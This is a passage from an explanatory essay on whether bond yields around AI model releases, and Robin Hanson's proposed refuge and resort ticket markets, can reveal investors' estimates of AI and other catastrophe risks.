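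The forum post is probably right about the survey, judging by the title of Russett and Slemrod's 1993 analysis of it, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. Some of the studies over time used the Doomsday Clock, where more minutes to midnight means less danger, so a positive correlation with saving is easy to misread. These are also correlations in small samples, and anxious people may differ from calm ones in age, income and many other ways.

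### Why fear or growth might not raise the rate

Nuclear war would also probably leave survivors, and a disaster that people can survive affects saving in the opposite way to one that kills everyone. Suppose each year brings a 1% chance of a disaster that halves everyone's income, and that bonds still pay afterwards. With log utility, an extra dollar is worth twice as much after the disaster, so the average value of a dollar next year rises by 1% and the interest rate falls by about one point. A 1% chance of extinction would raise the rate by about one point. If investors assign a 1% chance to each, the effects cancel and the rate doesn't move.

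If θ is 3, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much after incomes halve. A 1% chance of such a fall would lower the rate by nearly seven percentage points, far more than a 1% chance of extinction would raise it. The effect would be smaller if the disaster made the government default on its debts. Still, bond buyers who worry about AI may well be more worried about losing their jobs than about everyone dying.

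Expected abundance might not raise the rate either. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth may bring new goods as well as more of the old ones. If AI invents a treatment that adds 50 healthy years to a person's life, a rich person may want an extra dollar as much as a poorer person does today. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that, in a model where new goods keep an extra dollar this valuable, faster growth would not raise the interest rate.

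The same is true if people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's, and growth lifts everyone equally. In both models, however, the risk of extinction raises the rate. If investors' expectations about AI had clearly caused a rise, it would then be better evidence that they fear extinction than it is in the standard model, where they could equally be expecting faster growth.

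People may also save to own a share of the AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will eventually do the work people now do for wages, and that the share of this automated labour each household controls will depend on its wealth when the AI arrives. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand.

Interest rates rise in Maresca's model despite all this saving. When shares are proportional to wealth, the one-year rate is between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Households also accept a lower productive return on capital because owning it brings a larger share of the AI. Lenders might want compensation for giving up that share, which would explain why the interest rate rises above what capital earns in production. In that case, a high rate could come from competition for ownership of the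 AI, even if nobody expects the world to end.

Maresca reached the opposite result in a 2026 model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. If the people who buy safe bonds own few shares and expect to lose their wages, they expect to be poorer even as the economy booms, so they save.

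In simulations for the Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026*, transformative AI raises the natural rate of interest as long as consumers can afford what it produces. If automation takes away too much of their income, firms lose the customers who would make further automation profitable. In that case, the natural rate rises at first but ends up below where it started.

### Who would profit from noticing?

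Investors' fears affect interest rates only if enough investors trade on them. Yudkowsky objected that no trader profits from being right about doom. Halperin replied that a trader can profit if other investors come to share the fear before the catastrophe, or if the trader has borrowed at a low rate.

Existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise, so a trader who expects investors to become alarmed can sell bonds short, which means borrowing them, selling them, and buying them back later at a lower price. A fund of long-term bonds might lose about 20% of its value for each percentage point rates rise, so a three-point rise would earn a short seller about 60%. Chow and colleagues estimate that a rise of that size in long-term rates would cut the value of US Treasury debt by about $1 trillion.

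This bet pays only if other investors become worried while there is still time to enjoy the money. Chow and colleagues concede that it fails if AI kills everyone overnight, before the market reacts. They think anyone who rejects the bet for that reason must believe both that the catastrophe would be very sudden and that investors are very inattentive.

A pessimist can gain from borrowing even if nobody else ever changes their mind, for the same reason that she can gain from a prepaid bet. In an example from Chow and colleagues, someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year gains by borrowing at any rate below 100%. But she gains only by spending money sooner, and Colbourn's experience suggests that pessimists can't always get a loan.

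The incentives also favour sceptics. A sceptic who lends when fear has raised rates is repaid if and only if he is right, while a pessimist profits from a short sale only if others come to agree before the catastrophe. Sceptical lenders can therefore hold rates down, as in Yudkowsky's proposed gold market.

Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as roughly a wealth-weighted average of investors' views. If people with 5% of all wealth put the hazard rate at 10% a year and everyone else put it at zero, the interest rate would rise by only about half a percentage point. The unexplained rise in the natural rate since 2020 is twice that. The pessimists' influence also shrinks each year the world survives, because they spend more of their wealth than others do.

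Some readers of the 2023 post doubted that market prices reflected the fear at all. One suspected that most traders had not assigned any probability to transformative AI, in which case prices couldn't reveal one. Another answered that plenty of people at the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong. A third replied that Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off, and that an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and find someone to put up hundreds of millions of dollars.

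The wait is a problem even for a patient investor. One commenter imagined a trader who waits ten years for others to agree, and ends up with tens of millions of dollars and three years of normal life left. Traders who foresee this may never place the bet, which would make others less likely to profit from it.

Chow and colleagues defend the market with examples of traders quickly working out surprising things. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the company responsible before officials announced anything definite. Commenters disagreed about whether the market had done as well with Covid-19. US share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020, but a post on the Effective Altruism Forum had argued on 26 January that people should worry. One commenter defended the market's delay by pointing out that sustained spread in several countries outside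 China was confirmed only around 21 February.

All these traders could expect to collect their winnings in a functioning economy. Chow and colleagues cite two studies of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis that show why this matters. In one, Finer found that share prices fell further for companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba. An investor could profit from selling those shares if one city was destroyed and the rest of the country survived. In the other, Burdekin and Siklos concluded from share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico that investors saw very little risk of nuclear weapons being used. But an investor who expected a war to destroy everything had no reason to sell, since cash would be as useless as shares.

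## Treasury yields around the release of AI models

Nobody knows what long-term interest rates would be if investors expected nothing unusual from AI, so it is hard to infer a risk of extinction from the level of those rates. A sudden change is easier to interpret because investors' impatience probably doesn't vary much within a few weeks. If bond yields jump around the release of a new AI model, a change in investors' beliefs is a more likely cause than a change in their impatience.

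A bond's yield is the yearly return from buying it at today's price and holding it until it falls due, so the yield falls when the price rises. Suppose the real yield on a 20-year bond is 2.6% before a release and 2.5% after it. Impatience might account for one percentage point of that or for two, but if it is the same on both dates, it drops out of the difference. The interest-rate equation then leaves:

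change in yield ≈ change in hazard rate + θ × change in expected growth − change in the uncertainty term

Inferring investors' beliefs about AI from yield changes around model releases works only under certain conditions. Investors have to learn something about AI around the release date. Other news that moves bonds must not regularly arrive at the same time, and laboratories must not choose release dates based on the bond market. The bond has to be safe, or its yield will also reflect doubts about the government. And the people whose trades set the price have to stay much the same, because a shift of wealth from impatient people to patient ones would lower the yield even if nobody changed their mind.

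### Thirty releases in three years

Andrews and Farboodi used this strategy in their study of bond yields. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. For each release, they track yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before to 30 trading days after, and they repeat the analysis with 15 trading days on each side. They include the days before a release because outsiders often see a model before the public does. The evaluator METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week early.

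On average, yields on ordinary Treasury bonds fell by more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks after a model's release. Yields also fell on TIPS, the Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The falls typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks and rumours could explain this early start, but so could unrelated news.

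Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out two days apart, so their windows share nearly all their days. To correct for this, Andrews and Farboodi borrow a method from Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026). They estimate an average change in yields for each position in the window, such as five days before a release or three days after. When a day belongs to several windows, they assume that the effects add up. This corrects for the overlap completely only if every release has the same effect.

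### Chance, good news and bad news

Bond yields often move by ten basis points for no obvious reason, so Andrews and Farboodi compare the 30 dates with other dates in two ways.

The permutation test draws 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counts how often the random dates give a change in yields as extreme as the real one. It assumes that release dates are as good as random within a year, which would be wrong if one laboratory's release leads others to release sooner. The time-shift test allows for this by keeping the release dates fixed relative to each other and shifting the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It assumes that the statistical behaviour of yields stayed the same throughout the period, and it needs so much later data that only 22 of the 30 dates are usable.

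Andrews and Farboodi also sort the releases using Metaculus, where forecasters predict when somebody will announce the first general AI system. If the median forecast moved earlier in the weeks around a release, they count the release as good news about the pace of progress. There were 17 of these. The other 13, after which the forecast date was later, count as bad news. ("Good" here means only faster, so someone who fears AI might use the labels the other way round.)

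The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. These probabilities are adjusted for the number of maturities and bond types tested.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 with good news | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
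| 13 with bad news | 97.6% | 74.4% | 100% | 100% |

The evidence for an average effect across all 30 releases is fairly weak. Testing two windows gives two chances of a lucky result, so a simple correction doubles the smaller p-value, to 7.8% for the permutation test and 16% for the time-shift test. The evidence is stronger for the good-news releases, where the corrected p-values are 1.4% and 6%.

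A clear effect in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. A more direct check is to compare the change in yields with the shift in the forecast date. In the 15-day windows, yields tended to fall more when the date moved earlier by a larger amount, with a rank correlation of 0.50 for ten-year Treasury bonds and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS. In the 30-day windows, the correlations drop to 0.15 and 0.22, which could easily be chance.

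The good-news result also holds when any single date is removed, so it does not depend on the release of GPT-4, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. It can lose statistical significance if two or three particular dates are removed. With controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news, yields at longer maturities still fall significantly.

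Yields didn't rise around the bad-news releases, which is odd. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news may not have been very bad. On a different Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around good-news releases, but it also rose by 0.5 points around bad-news ones. However, that forecast was consistently above 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly move afterward, so the comparison depends on a few early releases.

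The consistent direction is also puzzling, because if investors use information well, pleasant and unpleasant surprises should roughly cancel out over many releases. In the September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi wrote that they had expected unusually large moves without a common direction. They found that yields moved by ordinary amounts and tended to fall. Andrews had thought that any effect would probably come from rising growth expectations, and called the fall "very, very surprising" in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*.

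### What changed between versions

The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), appeared in July 2025. It estimated that the average release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (doom or unlimited abundance) by 0.132 percentage points if growth expectations stayed the same. That figure came from the wrong set of dates. The September version replaced it with 0.208, using the median change around 15 releases in 2023 and 2024 from five laboratories, including DeepSeek.

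The July 2026 version has twice as many dates, leaves DeepSeek out of the main sample, and adds the time-shift test and the sorting into good and bad news. Its figure is 0.098, less than half the previous one. The new releases may not explain the drop, because Andrews and Farboodi also changed the bonds used in the calculation. In 2025 they used ordinary Treasury bonds with maturities of up to ten years, and in 2026 they used TIPS with maturities of up to 20 years.

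### One number and several unknown beliefs

The 0.098 figure comes from forward rates, which are interest rates fixed today for lending between two future dates. Andrews and Farboodi look at lending that starts ten years from now and assume that a single typical investor sets the price.

In their model, a change in expected growth or in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome moves all these forward rates by the same amount. A change in uncertainty about growth would tilt the curve, because growth compounds and the effect is therefore larger on longer loans. The rates shifted by −0.098 percentage points per release compared with other dates, and only 1.3% of the random sets of dates gave a lower figure. The tilt was no larger than chance would produce, so greater uncertainty about growth doesn't seem to explain the fall.

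With a risk aversion of two (the θ of the interest-rate equation), the result in percentage points is:

−0.098 = change in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome + 2 × change in yearly growth

Every row of this table satisfies the equation.

| Change in expected yearly growth | Change in yearly chance of doom or abundance |
|---|---|
| −0.049 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.098 |
| +0.050 | −0.198 |
| −0.100 | +0.102 |

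Andrews and Farboodi report the top two rows, in which only one belief changes. The last row shows that if a release made investors expect growth to be 0.1 points lower, the same fall in yields would mean they thought an extreme outcome had become more likely. The equation therefore doesn't determine whether the risk rose or fell.

A fall of 0.098 also combines changes in the chances of doom and abundance. It could consist of a rise of 0.05 in the yearly chance of doom and a fall of 0.148 in the yearly chance of abundance. The fall in expected growth in the top row also depends on the assumed risk aversion. It would be 0.098 points instead of 0.049 with log utility, and about 0.02 with a risk aversion of five.

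A lower chance of doom or abundance could explain part of the rise in bond prices, but not all of it. If only the chance that money becomes worthless had changed, then, by the price-ratio result, ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS due on the same date would have risen in price by the same proportion. At maturities of nine years and more, the ordinary bonds rose more, although the difference is only marginally significant at the shorter end of that range.

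The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Summed over 30 releases, it is a fall of 1.47 percentage points in yearly growth or 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. If the second figure were right, and news on other days didn't offset it, investors in late 2022 must have put the chance at 2.93% or more for every year after the first ten, which is at least 45% over years 11 to 30. The 30-year real interest rate was only about 1.6% at the time. The sum overstates the effect because overlapping windows count some days several times, but Andrews and Farboodi also find the magnitudes surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

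### Safer government debt

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron (April 2026), argues that good news about AI could make the government more likely to pay its debts in full. The value of government debt depends on future budget surpluses before interest payments. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises with it, but much of government spending doesn't. On the Congressional Budget Office's figures, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, so bondholders gain from it.

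Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of Treasury debt, now about $32 trillion, and could lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 70 basis points. They measure an average fall in yields of nine basis points over 15 days around the 17 release dates in the 2025 study. By their figures, investors would only have to expect about 0.013 percentage points more growth to produce that fall. It would then imply slight optimism about growth, whereas in Andrews and Farboodi's model it implies pessimism.

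If this explanation is right, catastrophe risk can't be inferred from Treasury yields alone, because yields would no longer depend only on how investors value future money. Suppose a release convinces investors that growth will be 0.03 percentage points higher and that the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 percentage points higher. The safer debt lowers the yield by 21 basis points and the extra risk raises it by 10, so the yield falls by 11. Anyone who attributed the whole change to catastrophe risk would wrongly conclude that investors had become less afraid.

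The evidence for this explanation is mixed. If investors had become less worried about default, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi find no strong pattern in the price of five-year insurance. Unless AI also made companies safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened around good-news releases, but it didn't.

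But investors can worry about the budget without expecting an outright default. They may fear, for example, that the government will let inflation erode the debt. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by PIMCO, a large bond investor, attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to term premia, the extra return investors want for the risks of holding long bonds. This fits the fiscal explanation, though less fear of inflation wouldn't easily explain why yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. The benefit also depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue. Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

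### Who gets the gains from AI

Even if government debt is perfectly safe, AI could lower yields by changing who has money to save. In the model of Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, AI takes over tasks that workers used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. The richer these owners get, the larger the share of their wealth they want to keep. In the long run the interest rate settles at:

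interest rate = ρ ÷ (1 + θW)

Here ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth, and θ is now the strength of their desire to hold wealth, not risk aversion. If ρ is 4% and θW rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the rate falls from 2.67% to 2.5%, even though impatience is the same and nobody has become less afraid of extinction.

The timing fits the model less well. In its July 2026 revision, investment demand pushes the interest rate up during the AI boom, and the rate ends up lower only after enough capital is in place. But around good-news releases, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities, where the boom should be keeping rates high.

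In Maresca's 2026 model, by contrast, people buy bonds because they expect to be poorer. Suppose the economy grows by 5% a year, wages fall by 1% a year, and wage earners buy most of the safe bonds. With impatience of 2% and log utility, they will accept a real interest rate of 1%, whereas someone whose income grew with the economy would want 7%. The low rate lasts only if shareholders don't borrow enough from wage earners to push it back up. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the extra return on shares over safe bonds also rises, from 6% to more than 20%.

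Farboodi told MIT Sloan that fear of job losses could explain the fall in yields, but that she and Andrews had no specific evidence for it. Under both models, yields would not be a reliable measure of catastrophe risk, because good news about AI could lower the interest rate while the perceived danger stayed the same or grew. Both models probably also imply that share prices would rise around good-news releases, as the owners of capital became richer. Andrews and Farboodi find that the S&P 500 and the shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA mostly moved as they did around random dates. But share prices are noisy, so a modest rise could have gone unnoticed.

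### Yields rise around open-weight releases

The four laboratories in the main sample keep their best models closed, so customers can use but not download them. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Björkegren studied 47 models released between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open-weight and 24 closed.

Yields on 30-year Treasury bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open-weight ones. Averaged over both kinds, the effect was close to zero. The rise around open-weight releases is only borderline significant by itself, but a gap this large between the two groups would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

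Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, and many are Chinese, but Björkegren finds that neither fact explains the difference. It also does not matter whether the Metaculus forecast moved earlier or later, although Andrews and Farboodi find that this matters a great deal among closed models. When they add 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fall around good-news releases, but the result is less significant.

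Björkegren's result fits the view that yields rise when investors see a greater risk of catastrophe. Critics of open-weight models warn that users can strip out their safeguards, and Yudkowsky has called releasing them "just sheer catastrophe". But yields could also rise because investors expect open-weight models to spread the benefits of AI more widely and raise growth, or expect many more firms to borrow to build on them.

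The falls and rises in yields roughly cancel, which undermines the claim that AI releases as a whole have made investors less afraid. The fiscal and distributional explanations would break the link between catastrophe risk and interest rates, but this result doesn't.

### What happens between releases

Long-term yields have risen overall, despite falling around closed releases. In May 2026 the 30-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2007, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). Analysts attributed the rise to inflation fears, changing expectations about the Federal Reserve, and the amount technology companies were borrowing. The Dallas Fed (2026) cited Wall Street estimates that companies would issue about $300 billion of investment-grade bonds for AI during the year. The extra long-term debt could be equivalent to about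 an eighth of what the Treasury adds through its own borrowing.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their investment. This spending is also hard to reconcile with the idea that investors have become pessimistic about growth. But the people approving it may be more optimistic than the people buying bonds, or they may expect large profits for their own firms without much growth elsewhere.

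The release dates also cover only some of the news about AI. Investors can learn about its dangers from a safety report, an accident or a conversation. If their estimate of the yearly risk of extinction rose steadily by half a percentage point over three years, yields would rise by about a third of a basis point a week. A comparison of release dates with other dates would miss this change, despite its importance for humanity.

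## Hanson's refuge and resort tickets

Bonds, private bets and event contracts all pay in money, so they are worthless after a catastrophe that makes money useless. Hanson, who had objected to Yudkowsky's gold bet, proposed trading tickets to a shelter instead. People can buy a ticket now, and it stays valuable until very close to the end of the world.

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007) assumed that humanity could recover from about a hundred survivors living near each other, and suggested building refuges to keep that many people alive. He added the idea of tradable tickets the following year, in a conference talk and a blog post called *Refuge Markets*. His fullest account is another post, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, which he wrote after speaking to the Society for Risk Analysis in December 2010.

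### The design

The 2008 refuge might be hidden in a mine and stocked with years of food and power. Ten technicians and thirty amateurs would live there with forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, who would be included because the survivors might have to start again without industry. The refuge would stay locked to keep out pandemics, opening every six months for supplies and new residents.

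The 2010 version is closer to a hotel. Hanson's example is a $2 million shelter that holds 36 people and has air, water, food and power for four years, or just under $14,000 per person per year. Experts run the refuge and decide when a disaster justifies sealing it. Anyone inside when they seal it stays until they reopen it.

Each refuge has a resort next to it that is just as spartan but offers little protection. Hanson imagined a refuge dug under a cheap hotel near an airport. The organisers auction refuge tickets and resort tickets for particular dates years ahead, and the buyers can resell them. All ticket holders report to the resort, and staff escort those with refuge tickets to the refuge.

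A market maker, a trader who is always willing to trade, swaps refuge tickets for resort tickets at a ratio that moves with demand. Better-informed traders will win money from the market maker, so somebody has to subsidise it. Hanson proposed using the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket as the indicator of disaster risk.

### Why interest rates drop out

Suppose a stay at either the refuge or the resort is worth $100 in normal times. A refuge ticket also gives its holder a chance of shelter in a disaster. Being in the shelter during a disaster is worth another $1 million to her, meaning she would pay $1,000 for a one in a thousand chance of needing a place and getting it. If the risk of a disaster during the stay is 1% and she has a 50% chance of arriving in time, the protection is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $5,000, on average. The refuge ticket is therefore worth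 $5,100 on the day, and the resort ticket is worth $100.

Both tickets are for the same date, so the wait lowers both prices by the same proportion. The table shows what they would cost 20 years in advance if nobody expected a disaster before then.

| Interest rate | Refuge ticket | Resort ticket | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5,100 | $100 | 51 |
| 2% | $3,432 | $67 | 51 |
| 5% | $1,922 | $38 | 51 |

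In symbols, let p be the risk of a disaster during the stay, a the chance of arriving in time, V the value of a place in a disaster and R the value of an ordinary stay. As before, D is the discount factor and S is the chance that the world survives until the stay begins. Then:

refuge price = D × S × (R + p × a × V)

resort price = D × S × R

ratio = 1 + p × a × V ÷ R

D and S cancel, so the ratio measures only the danger during the stay, assuming the world survives until then. Estimating the risk over 20 years requires tickets for every period in those years. If the refuge opens every six months and each stay carries a 1% risk, the chance of getting through all 40 periods without a disaster is 0.99^40, or about 67%. Survival contracts of many lengths could not provide this figure because each new date added another unknown discount rate.

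Changes in general wealth only roughly cancel out of the ratio V ÷ R. If people become twice as rich and will pay twice as much both for a hotel room and for their lives, the ratio stays the same. But if they will pay twice as much for their lives and only one and a half times as much for the room, it rises from 51 to about 68, as if the risk had grown by a third. A festival in town that doubled the value of a stay would lower the ratio from 51 to about 26, even though the risk had not changed.

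An observer could avoid the festival problem by subtracting the resort price from the refuge price and dividing the difference by the price of a bond due on the same date. That gives p × a × V, which leaves out the value of an ordinary stay. But this calculation no longer corrects for general wealth, so neither calculation is better in every case.

Paying in resort tickets also has a practical difficulty. At 51 resort tickets to one refuge ticket, all the tickets to a 36-bed resort would not be enough to buy a single place in the refuge. Hanson allowed for fractions of a ticket through a lottery, so someone could swap one resort ticket for a 1 in 51 chance of a refuge ticket.

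### What stays mixed with the risk

The observer now has to know the value of a place in the refuge and its owner's chance of reaching it, rather than the discount rate. Each row of this table gives a ratio of 51.

| Risk during the stay | Chance of arriving in time | Value of a place in a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | $10 million |
| 1% | 50% | $1 million |
| 5% | 10% | $1 million |
| 10% | 50% | $100,000 |

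The ratio is therefore a poor guide to the level of risk, but it is better for tracking changes. If the risk doubles from 1% to 2% and nothing else changes, the ratio rises from 51 to 101. An observer who subtracts one from each figure gets 50 and 100, and can tell that the risk has doubled without knowing its level.

The ratio of refuge to resort ticket prices also responds strongly to small risks. In an interest-bearing event market, a 0.1% extinction risk might move the price by a twentieth of a cent. A 0.1% disaster risk raises the ticket ratio from 1 to 6, because ticket prices reflect the risk multiplied by the value of a life.

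But the chance of reaching the shelter in time often changes with the kind of disaster traders expect. A pandemic may give people weeks of warning, while missiles give them minutes. If traders stop worrying about pandemics and start worrying about missiles, the chance of arriving in time might fall from 50% to 10%, and the risk could then grow fivefold without changing the ratio. Ticket holders who move in at the start of their stay avoid this problem, but they have to live in a shelter in normal times.

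The number of places for sale also affects the price. With 36 places, the price depends on the few people who are most frightened, or rich enough to pay the most for safety, rather than on the average person. If a second refuge opened nearby, the ratio would fall. Hanson admitted he didn't know how best to correct for the local supply of places, or how to combine prices from many pairs of refuges and resorts.

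### Why a ticket can register a catastrophe

Dividing one financial price by another cancels out the risk that money will become worthless. That risk does not cancel for a refuge ticket, because the buyer pays while money still works and, if the disaster comes, receives a place in a shelter, whose value doesn't depend on money. The ticket is worth most in the futures where a bond is worth nothing, so its price roughly doubles relative to the bond's when the risk doubles.

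This also solves the problem of reselling, since the last holder of a refuge ticket gets a place in the refuge instead of nothing. So a speculator who doesn't want to live underground can buy the ticket cheaply and count on selling it to someone who wants the place.

### Tickets that depend on an event or a policy

Hanson thought the most valuable information would come from tickets that are valid only under some condition. One of his examples is a ticket for a certain date that works only if the United States and Russia have just broken off diplomatic relations. Another depends on a nuclear attack on a city somewhere.

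Suppose traders see a 2% chance of a diplomatic break and, if the break happens, a 5% risk of disaster during the stay. Leaving out interest, the conditional resort ticket costs 2% of $100, or $2, and the conditional refuge ticket costs 2% of $25,100, or $502. The refuge ticket therefore costs 251 times as much as the resort ticket. The chance of the break doesn't affect this ratio, because it multiplies both prices. Dividing the price of the conditional resort ticket by the price of an ordinary resort ticket gives the chance of the break.

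The same method could help compare policies. Suppose a government is considering a programme to cool the climate, and the market maker trades tickets that are valid only if the programme has begun by a given date, alongside others that are valid only if it hasn't. If the ratio is 41 with the programme and 51 without it, then:

risk with the programme ÷ risk without it = (41 − 1) ÷ (51 − 1) = 0.8

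The value of a place in the refuge and the chance of reaching it cancel out if the programme doesn't affect them, so the ticket prices imply that the risk is a fifth lower with the programme. This comparison is the best use of the tickets because it doesn't require estimating the quantities that obscure the level of risk.

The programme would not necessarily cause the reduction. A government might start it only after an alarming rise in temperature, and tickets conditional on the programme would then be expensive even if it helped. Conditional bets on an AI moratorium have the same weakness. A policy can also change the other quantities. Better roads to the refuge would raise the ratio because more ticket holders would get there in time, and a careless observer would conclude that the roads had made a catastrophe more likely.

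Hanson also suggested refuges of different strengths, whose prices would show how large a disaster traders expect. If a place in a basement costs 31 resort tickets and a place in a deep shelter costs 51, then 30 of the shelter's 50 extra tickets pay for protection that the basement already gives. If both places are equally easy to reach and equally valuable in a disaster they can survive, these prices imply that three fifths of the danger comes from disasters mild enough for the basement to withstand.

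He thought all these tickets would probably avoid gambling laws, because they are futures contracts for a physical service.

### No-shows and broken promises

To allow for no-shows, Hanson would sell several tickets to each place at different priorities. If some first-priority holders don't arrive, the refuge would draw lots among the second-priority holders who did, then among the third-priority holders. He would use the total price of all the tickets to a place, which should depend less on anyone's chance of getting there.

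Suppose three people hold tickets to one place, and each has an independent 50% chance of arriving. At least one arrives 87.5% of the time. If each person's chance drops to 30%, the first-priority ticket loses 40% of its value as protection. But at least one person still arrives 66% of the time, so the three tickets together lose only 25% of theirs. If the disaster closes the only road, however, none of them can arrive, and the extra tickets don't help.

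The staff might also refuse to admit ticket holders. Hanson replied that the prices are useful as long as there is a substantial chance that the refuge will honour its tickets. If that chance is 25%, the ratio in the main example is 13.5 instead of 51. A policy that halves the risk still halves the amount by which the ratio exceeds one, from 12.5 to 6.25. Refusals would distort the comparison between policies only if traders thought them more likely under one policy than another, and Hanson asked which policies could plausibly have that effect. One possible example is an emergency law that lets officials take over private shelters.

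His reply works less well for tickets that depend on a crisis. A reader of *Refuge Markets* objected that if the United States and Russia were about to break off relations, people in power would confiscate all the tickets, and the judges who should enforce them might change their priorities. If a refuge has a 50% chance of honouring its tickets in ordinary times and a 10% chance after a diplomatic break, the risk of disaster could be five times higher after the break without changing the ratio.

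Hanson's 2007 chapter argues that people care less about their future reputation in a severe crisis. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one to save his own life, and when others expect this, they stop relying on the courts too. Hanson also warned that desperate people might loot a refuge, so it might have to be isolated, well defended or secret. Isolation and secrecy are hard to reconcile with a ticket market, because buyers need to know where the refuge is, and the 2010 design puts some refuges near major transport links so that people can reach them.

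In the discussion under *Compare Refuge, Resort*, one reader warned against inferring the probability of the world ending from an option price, because the option depends on "the world ending plus a lot of other stuff". Without markets in the other stuff, the estimate would be biased. For refuge tickets, the missing markets would include ones on blocked roads and dishonest staff. But a contract that pays when staff turn people away would have to pay during the disaster, in something still worth having, most obviously a place in another refuge.

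### Slow correction and weak incentives

*Futarchy xrisks and near misses* raises a problem that would remain even if every refuge worked as promised. People who overestimate the danger gradually lose their money buying expensive tickets they don't need, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until a disaster happens, and perhaps not even then. The essay therefore argues for markets in near misses instead, because near misses happen more often.

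Suppose the true risk is 1% per six-month stay, but most traders believe it is 0.1%, so the ratio is 6 instead of 51. There is an 82% chance that ten years pass without a disaster. If that happens, anyone who bought refuge tickets at the market price during those years would lose money and look foolish, even though the tickets were far too cheap.

In the abstract of his 2010 talk, which appears in GCRI's *Global Catastrophic Risks Sessions*, Hanson also conceded that speculators have less incentive to forecast the distant future. He answered that every way of forecasting it has this problem. Taking the ratio removes the interest rate from the price, but traders still wait just as long for their money.

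Hanson did not expect ticket sales to pay for the refuges. With a risk of one in ten thousand per stay, protection in the main example is worth $50. Selling all 36 places twice a year would bring in an extra $3,600 a year for a shelter that cost $2 million. He wrote that others would have to pay the rest, in return for the information and a better chance that humanity survives.

### Catastrophes that no shelter survives

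Fox points out that a shelter ticket is useful only in futures where shelters help, where the holder has time to reach one alive, and where people still respect tickets. The first condition excludes many of the catastrophes that worry people most. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) lists several that would probably kill everyone in a refuge too, including runaway AI, alien invasion and self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the biosphere.

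In a catastrophe that kills everyone, a refuge ticket is worth as little as a resort ticket. If traders come to see a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone before or during the stay, and the other risks keep the same proportions, both prices fall by a tenth and their ratio remains 51. The ratio would therefore not measure the risk of the disaster that Yudkowsky and Colbourn bet on either. It would only reflect the risk of catastrophes in which money is worthless but a shelter still has value.

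The ratio also reflects many disasters that don't threaten humanity's survival. Beckstead cites a 1979 report for the US Congress, which estimated that an all-out nuclear war would kill 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of people in the Soviet Union within 30 days. A place in a refuge would be extremely valuable in such a war, but billions of people elsewhere would survive the first month without one. Beckstead thinks only two proposed catastrophes could plausibly leave people in refuges as the sole survivors: an engineered pandemic and a war with cobalt bombs designed to spread lasting radiation. He is doubtful about both.

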